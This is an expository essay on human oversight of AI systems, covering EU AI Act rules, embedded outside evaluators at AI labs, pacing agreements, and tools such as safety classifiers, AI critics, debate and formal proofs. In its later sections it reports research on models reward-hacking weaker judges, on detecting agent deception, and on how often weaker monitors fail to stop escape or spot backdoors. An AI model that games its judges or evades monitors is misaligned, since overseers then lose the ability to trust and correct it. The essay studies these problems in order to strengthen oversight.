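The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people will repay a loan. *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks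 and autonomy. When a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Suppose an AI system at a bank scores 600 loan applications an hour, and one officer reviews the scores. The bank gives her a course on automation bias, an explanation beside each score, and buttons to reverse a score or stop the system. The bank has then taken steps under every heading of Article 14, but if she needs four minutes to understand each application, she can still understand only 15 an hour. The article sets no minimum time per decision, no maximum workload and no share of errors she must catch. A court might rule that six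 seconds per applicant isn't effective oversight, but until one does, the bank can't be sure whether its review complies.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also splits responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between the company that provides a system and the one that uses it. The provider has to enable the officer to be aware of the bias, but her employer decides how many files she gets. Awareness is also a modest goal, since someone can know about automation bias and still have no time to resist it.

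Even so, Article 14 would give an officer a way to reverse a score, without which more time would be useless to her. It would probably not help the bank officer in the earlier examples, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates are fixed and no longer depend on the standards. A system already in use before its date falls under the Act only if someone significantly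 changes its design afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply regardless. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated processing of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. It would therefore cover a simple lookup table like Cigna's, which the AI Act probably wouldn't. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

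Regulators don't accept that a decision stops being "solely" automated because an employee clicks "approve" at the end. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, they expect the reviewer to have the power to change the outcome and to know enough to judge the whole case. By that test, a European insurer whose doctors refused claims at 1.2 seconds each would be making automated decisions, even if the doctors signed them. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender gives the final answer. The court based its ruling on what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, rather than formal authority.

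The European Commission seems to be taking the same approach to the AI Act. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a hiring system may count as high-risk because of its actual influence, even if a person formally makes the final choice.

Article 22 therefore has a better test for rubber-stamping than Article 14, but the people who need its protection rarely have the evidence to invoke it. A refused applicant can't see how long anyone looked at her file, just as Cigna's patients couldn't tell which process had refused their claims.

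### Asking for proof that oversight works

Ben Green, whose experiment with Chen on risk scores was described earlier, made the best-known criticism of such duties. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He objects first that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and the experiments described earlier mostly support this. His second objection is that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a dubious system, point to the official who supervises it, and blame her when it fails. This objection would hold even if she had unlimited time for each case, because closer supervision can't make an algorithm suitable for a decision it shouldn't be used to make.

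In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents. Their study for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that an overseer must know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies mostly give overseers the ability to intervene, and sometimes control over the system, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

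One of their examples comes from a study of a system called Magentic-One. Its five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in total, when asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Reading the messages at 238 words a minute would take about half an hour. Looking up the birthplaces would probably be quicker, so for a question like this an overseer can ignore the log and check the answer.

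That shortcut fails when the method matters. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked.

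In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground, and they also had a check for this that took seconds. The front legs of a walking fly alternate, so if a plot of their positions doesn't show this, something has gone wrong. But the plot wouldn't reveal labels that were all off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers. Passi and Singh's cases show in detail how oversight fails, but they come from a team whose job was to look for failures, so they don't show how often it fails elsewhere.

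They propose taking most of the burden off the user. Builders should let her click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Her employer should give her time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Before buying the agent, the employer should also secure access to its logs, since a vendor may be less forthcoming after an accident. The AI Act settles few of these details. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how companies should carry out the overseer's job, how anyone will enforce it or who the overseer is. She cites a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors hired to grade AI answers because they let AI do the grading.

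Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that research supports the proposed form of human oversight, and then to submit that case to public review. The World Economic Forum's article likewise calls for rules requiring a demonstrated ability to override a system and regular practice without it, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot.

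A bank could gather such evidence by planting 100 wrong scores among an officer's normal files and having her work at her normal pace. If she reversed 80 of them, her true rate of catching errors of that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The bank would also have to count the correct scores she reversed, because the aim is for her and the system together to do better than the system alone. If they didn't, the bank would have to justify the system without relying on her review.

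Unlike a training certificate or a stop button, such a test would expose the officer who has six seconds per file. But it would have the same limits as the planted errors described earlier. A new version of the system might also make different mistakes, so a bank whose vendor updated the software every month would need to keep testing.

### Disclosure to people with no time to read

A rule that makes a company publish more can leave its customers no better informed. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of each new website she visited in a year. A typical policy had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes, and they put the number of sites at 1,462:

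$$1{,}462 \times 10\ \text{minutes} \approx 244\ \text{hours}.$$

That is six working weeks. The figures are old, and nobody needs to read every policy in full, but a reader who spent six hours a year on policies would get through only 36 of them. She would also gain little by it, because disclosure at best informs her of the terms without giving her a say in them, and she usually has to accept them or leave the site.

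A label avoids the reading problem because a reader can take in "made with AI" in a second. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes. The Commission published 43 pages of guidelines on these duties on 12 November. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, objects that a label tells readers how the content was made, but not whether it is true, who stands behind it or what to do if it is wrong. The people most responsible for fraud are also the least likely to label their content. The Act therefore requires providers of generative systems to embed marks that software can detect, which helps platforms filter content but doesn't help a person looking at it.

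Machine-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. An editor could therefore rubber-stamp 50 articles in a minute and publish them unlabelled. Jones Walker reads several parts of the guidelines as depending on whether someone exercised real control, so such an editor might not satisfy them. A regulator would still have to find out how long the editor had spent reviewing the articles.

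Disclosure works better when it relies on a few determined readers than on millions of hurried ones. Most Cigna patients would never have read the company's internal documents, but a handful of reporters did, and their findings reached everyone else in a short article. A regulator can also read on the public's behalf, and it can demand information that a company leaves out. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models. Some concerned safety and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act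 Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

A regulator that receives thousands of pages needs people who can understand them. According to the World Economic Forum's article, the AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, where most of it is found, though the article gives no staffing figures. Officials who learned the subject at a company may share its assumptions or hope to return. Strict rules against hiring them would make the office more independent but less able to tell when a company's answer is evasive. The Act's panel of independent scientists, which can alert the AI Office to serious risks, is a partial remedy.

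### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes external audits.

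Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the secret material and report their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms at Anthropic differ from Apollo's at OpenAI.

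| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Offices, hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI joins in before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
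| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

The column on Anthropic is based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which also reports that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Only METR has employee-level access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

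Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the work itself, which OpenAI took on voluntarily, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

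Both programs improve on what came before. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's complaint that it had little time to test OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o4-mini. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. An evaluator who stays for months and can publish an unwelcome finding is in a much stronger position. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, but it still includes work inside the company on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

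The evaluators' reading capacity is also limited. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, warns that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a team of six will spend most of its capacity keeping up. Six people each reading for 40 hours a week would get through about 3.4 million words. In the same week, a single agent writing around the clock at the rate assumed earlier, 4,500 words a minute, would produce 45 million.

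Krell's comparison with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners, is fair, but no examiner reads every loan, and six people could learn a lot from a good sample. Access would let them choose the sample themselves and ask why a record is missing, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to do before OpenAI gave them a fuller set. They would still probably miss rare failures, and if they used AI to search the remaining records, they would depend on its summaries, as those investigators did.

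Their independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Commercial ties are easier to measure. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it will pay another of its evaluators, Accenture, directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures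 and cooling-off periods. These could reduce such conflicts, but the company would still choose its evaluators.

Gyges's strongest point is that a bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. If METR finds a serious danger, it can tell the company and the public, but it can't stop a training run. Someone with formal authority would have to act on its report. Governments can act, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and often takes years.

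### A slower pace

Oversight, disclosure and audits are meant to help people keep up. Developers could instead slow down. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argued for a slower pace in July 2026, and Amodei's essay followed in September. Besides evaluators, he asks for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and for countries to cooperate.

In the earlier example, a developer releases a new model every month and a regulator needs six months to study one. The regulator can study two of the twelve models released in a year, so ten go unexamined. If the developer slows to one release every three months, only two go unexamined. The main advantage of a slower pace is that the regulator can examine a larger share of models without reading faster or, as rules and tests require, knowing in advance what to look for.

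The gain disappears if each release contains three months' worth of progress, because capability then grows as fast as before. Slowing that growth would require limiting something like the computing power used for training, not just the number of launches. Institutions also have to use the extra time to understand the systems. In Yan's experiment, people who spent longer on each request blocked no more of the excessive actions, and institutions could likewise spend an extra year without understanding the systems any better.

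Slower development also does not slow machines already in use. The bank officer's program would still send her ten files a minute even if no company trained another model for a decade. Slowing those machines requires a different kind of rule, such as the trading halts described earlier or a cap on how many freezes the program may propose.

Competition is the usual objection. Imagine two developers who each earn 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other 2. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. They could keep an agreement if cheating were costly enough. If evaluators detect a cheat with probability $q$ and the penalty is $F$, slowing down is at least as good as cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement when

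$$8 \ge 10 - qF, \quad \text{or} \quad qF \ge 2.$$

With an even chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 4. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", and in this example they raise the chance of detection, $q$. But if the penalty $F$ is zero, even certain detection doesn't deter racing. The only penalties for breaking a voluntary promise come from customers, investors and public opinion, and these may be too weak when the prize for racing is large.

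The agreement also has to include every serious rival. A company that slows down while another races earns 2 instead of a possible 5, so a competitor outside the agreement, perhaps in another country, can undo it. Rivals who agree to develop their products more slowly may also violate antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting competition at their customers' expense. Governments could solve both problems by setting a common limit, though people would then wait longer for any benefits from the delayed systems.

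The US administration has shown no wish to slow AI development. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Audits were easier to agree on. According to Reuters, AI companies present outside evaluators as a guardrail that makes development safer without slowing it, which is much less than Amodei calls for in his essay. Officials in Brussels, according to Uuk, were looking towards a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections in November.

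## Technical aids: tests of tools that help people check machines

An overseer with the legal right to stop a machine still has limited time to understand what it is doing. Technical aids are meant to help her use that time better. Some tools select what she should read, or read it for her and report what they find. Others let her check a result without following all the work behind it.

### Selective review

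In selective review, software scores each proposed action by risk, lets the low-risk ones go ahead and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer can then focus on consequential decisions instead of requests that anyone would approve.

Anthropic uses an extreme version in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, the agent used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a model called a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those it rates as risky. The user gets an approval request only if the agent keeps trying.

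In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests, and that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Most commands are probably routine, so a test on dangerous commands is more informative than the approval rate. According to Hyrax, a software blog, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

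Anthropic sells the product it tested, and a comparison on dangerous commands can't show how many harmless ones the classifier blocks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable outside test, in which the classifier missed 81% of risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Both results could be right if the classifier handles obvious dangers well and ambiguous cases badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intention is unclear or the classifier has too little context. The user could help most in those cases because she knows what she meant.

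Yan's experiment suggested that cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee better decisions on the rest. People may pay more attention to larger decisions, however. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Users may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they seem to read the plans.

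The benefit of selective review depends on the ranking's accuracy. Suppose the bank officer receives 600 freezes an hour, 12 of them mistaken, and reads the 15 that the software ranks as most doubtful. The ranking's accuracy is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen mistaken freeze as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one.

| Accuracy of the ranking | Mistakes she catches per hour | Mistakes she misses |
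|---|---|---|
| 50% (random order) | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 10.7 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 12 | 0 |

These figures assume that the scores of correct and mistaken freezes follow bell curves of equal width, and that she recognises every mistake she reads. With a ranking that is 90% accurate, she still misses most of the mistakes, because correct freezes outnumber mistaken ones by 49 to 1 and the few that the software ranks too high fill most of her 15 places. To catch 11 of the 12 mistakes, she would have to read about 207 files an hour with the 90% ranking, or 28 with the 99% ranking.

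The ranking should also reflect how much harm a mistake would do. If a freeze has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a hospital's payroll, at a cost of $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000. A 50% chance of a $200 inconvenience has an expected loss of $100. She should read the hospital's file first, even though that freeze is probably correct.

Another option is to rank actions by the software's own uncertainty. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines an AI judge that accepts answers when its confidence is high and passes the rest on. The judge made some errors with high confidence, and the paper concludes that no automated judge should make consequential decisions alone. A person will never see a confident error unless someone also samples the actions the software let through.

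### AI-assisted review

An assistant can also read all the work and give the overseer a summary, a list of possible faults (a critique) or answers to her questions. Critiques are the easiest of these to test, because researchers can plant a fault and see whether the reviewer finds it. A fair test also counts false alarms, since a critic that flags everything will find every fault.

In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code and gave its critiques to paid reviewers. Reviewers with the model caught more bugs than reviewers without it. They caught about as many as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The model is now old, and current critics may differ in how many bugs they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

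Everyday use looks less encouraging. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied AI-written pull requests on GitHub. Developers merged 68.4% of the requests with comments only from people, but 45.2% of those with comments only from automated review tools. The researchers sorted the comments on 98 abandoned requests from the second group. In 60% of these requests, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantive problem, such as a crash, a security hole or a poor design. On average, about 20% of the comments from GitHub's tool Copilot did.

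Chowdhury and colleagues think this noise contributed to the failures. But they did not sort the comments on merged requests, which may have been just as noisy. A request that no person comments on may also have been unwanted from the start. They also cite a larger analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI tools. Developers seem to ignore many false alarms instead of accepting them, but they may also ignore real faults.

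An assistant that answers questions may also mislead. The best recent tests are experiments that compare debate with a single adviser.

### Debate between models

Debate is the best-studied method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right.

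A judge may need far less information to settle a dispute about a piece of work than to check all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a method called cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long computation. The other, Bob, either accepts all the results or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. This is enough because an honest Bob can point to a mistake if Alice made one, and any step he picks will be correct if she didn't.

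In their model, each step combines two bits into one. The judge reads the location that Bob gives, the two inputs and Alice's result. For a computation of $s$ steps, that takes

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A million steps require about 23 bits and a billion about 33, or roughly three seconds' worth at the 10 bits per second of human behavior. The paper proves that judges need similarly few bits for any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes extremely long.

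The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge can check any single step without error. In a real dispute, a debater may recognize that a long argument is wrong without finding the faulty step. Some disputes also can't be settled by checking one step. The bank officer could settle whether a program had added up a customer's transfers correctly, but not whether the customer seemed honest.

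*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. Later, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed when the debaters did not have this advantage.

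The newer experiments test people on subjects about which they already hold beliefs, many of them false. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Carro and colleagues tested people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others had a single adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

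The single adviser resembles the persuasive AI systems in the earlier experiments, which also spoke without an opponent. Debate gives the listener a second machine, as fast as the first, to find the weak points in the first one's case. But the benefit is smaller than it looks, because the people who read debates started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. They finished about nine points ahead of the people with an adviser, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

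A judge who is right 58% of the time can't be the only safeguard. Carro and colleagues found two ways to improve accuracy. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. An organisation could accept those judgments and examine the rest more slowly. Group votes that gave more weight to more confident judges were right 65.3% of the time, and discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

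These debates had six turns of up to 100 words each, so reading one takes up to two and a half minutes at 238 words a minute. That would save the bank officer little time, since she understands a file in four minutes. Debate would save more time when a short dispute replaces weeks of work.

An AI judge would be faster than a person, but AI judges were less reliable in these tests. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. In the COVID-19 study, however, models that imitated people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people.

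Oversight becomes harder as the gap in capability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for each one lost. With a gap of 400 points in general capability, they estimated these rates of successful oversight:

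| Task of the weaker model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Judge a debate | 51.7% |
| Find the hidden villain in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spot a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These rates are for a chain of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 90% of the time works only 73% of the time. The rates fell further when the overseen system was even stronger.

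Debate performed best because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. This was presumably because each debater faced an equally capable opponent. The method would lose this advantage if the debaters cooperated to fool the judge, which the experiment did not allow for. All the players were AI models, so the percentages don't apply to people. But human judges stay much the same while debaters improve, whereas a company can replace an AI judge with a better one. Bodkin and colleagues write that no leading AI company has been documented using methods of this kind in production.

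### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker gives stronger assurance than a judge, but only for claims that someone can state in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a mathematician or an AI system first states the theorem formally, then writes a proof in which every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, earlier steps or established theorems. A small core program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, however long or well written the proof is.

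In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without one could contain errors. A specialist who needed a week to check each manuscript would take about 14 years to check all 722. If every result had a Lean proof and she needed half a day to check that the formal statement was the right one, she could finish in about 72 working weeks. The checking times are guesses, but Lean proofs would save a lot of time under most assumptions.

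She can't skip the statement, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes what someone wrote down. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates $3-5$ as 0. The statement

$$a - b \ge 0 \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a \text{ and } b$$

is therefore a theorem in Lean, though it is false in ordinary arithmetic. The same thing could happen at the bank. A vendor might prove that its program never freezes an innocent customer's account, having defined "innocent" as "not flagged by the program". The proof would be flawless and worthless. The officer wouldn't have to follow the proof to notice this, but she would have to read the definition.

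A checked proof may also leave people without an explanation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated research could be harder to understand, for instance if it used new mathematics. A mathematician could then know that a theorem was true without knowing why, and depend on the machine to extend the result.

Formal methods can also check what an agent does. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested ways of detecting deception in records of agents' behavior, using language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as both agents and judges. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, even when the judges reasoned step by step. Judges that used formal checks stayed above 90% accuracy for agents of every size, and even the smallest judge did well against the largest agents. As in mathematics, someone first has to state the rules correctly.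 A bank can specify that a program must never freeze more than 100 accounts an hour, but it has no formal definition of a suspicious customer.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies, in which independent auditors question staff about work they directed or approved, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. They quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

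The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one person must know the answer and must have known it when the team approved the work. Staff don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can fully explain that.

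*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) suggests what auditors might examine. AI agents wrote all of the study's code, ran its experiments and checked its citations. The author designed each stage, reviewing a written specification before it ran and the results afterwards. An auditor might ask how the scoring code handles a missing answer. The author may well know, but someone could review the specifications and results carefully and still not know.

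If the team fails, the company has to hold back every system that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything. Approving work without understanding it would then delay a release instead of speeding it up.

Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they would combine random samples with cases that look risky. If a fraction $f$ of the work would fail, $n$ random audits find at least one failure with probability

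$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The meetings would take about 26 hours, and preparation would take much longer. With a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The method is meant to detect a general loss of understanding and would often miss a single neglected component.

No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit might help by itself. They want audits to have no effect on performance reviews, but a manager whose release is late may still think less of the people who couldn't answer. Nobody knows whether teams that pass make fewer mistakes, since people can understand an experiment thoroughly and still design it badly.

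### Trusting the helper

Most of these aids put another fast machine between the overseer and the work. An overseer who can't check the agent may be equally unable to check the classifier, critic or debater that reports on it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have no choice but to ask one copy of the company's model Astra to read the output of another.

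People rely on some machines without checking them. Chan and colleagues compare AI tools for oversight with high-level programming languages, which let programmers build complex software without writing the processor's instructions themselves. The compilers that translate these languages follow fixed rules and seldom make mistakes. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that language models respond to small changes in wording and often misstate their confidence.

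A helper can also learn to exploit whoever judges it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. When the solver worked alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy with the critic peaked at 74.7% and held, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it.

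In early trials, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle faults. They believe training by debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless designers restrict the players. No people took part, but people also seem to find an AI more persuasive when it makes more claims.

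One defence is to use checkers that have different weaknesses. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same faults. Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI review tools often check code written by a model from the same provider. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from five models, but slightly lowered it in panels of copies of one model. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors will partly overlap.

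Spot checks measure how often a helper fails, even if nobody understands how it works. Suppose a classifier lets 10,000 actions through, and a person examines 300 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. She can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, but nearly 100 could still be harmful. She also has to recognise harmful actions, which will become harder as the work grows more complex.

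The most durable defence may be to ask for results that are easy to check. An overseer can check a Lean proof, or a debater's claim that a sum is wrong, without trusting its source. Checking is easier in some fields than in others. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software, where programs can check the output and errors show up quickly. Agents struggle in law, where a qualified person has to judge the result, and in long-term planning, where nobody can say in advance whether a plan is the best one.

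The choice of checking tool also affects who holds power. Anthropic supplies both Claude Code and the classifier that approves or blocks its actions, so a customer who uses auto mode hands many small decisions to the company whose agent she is supervising. She could keep some control by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and counting how many the classifier stops.
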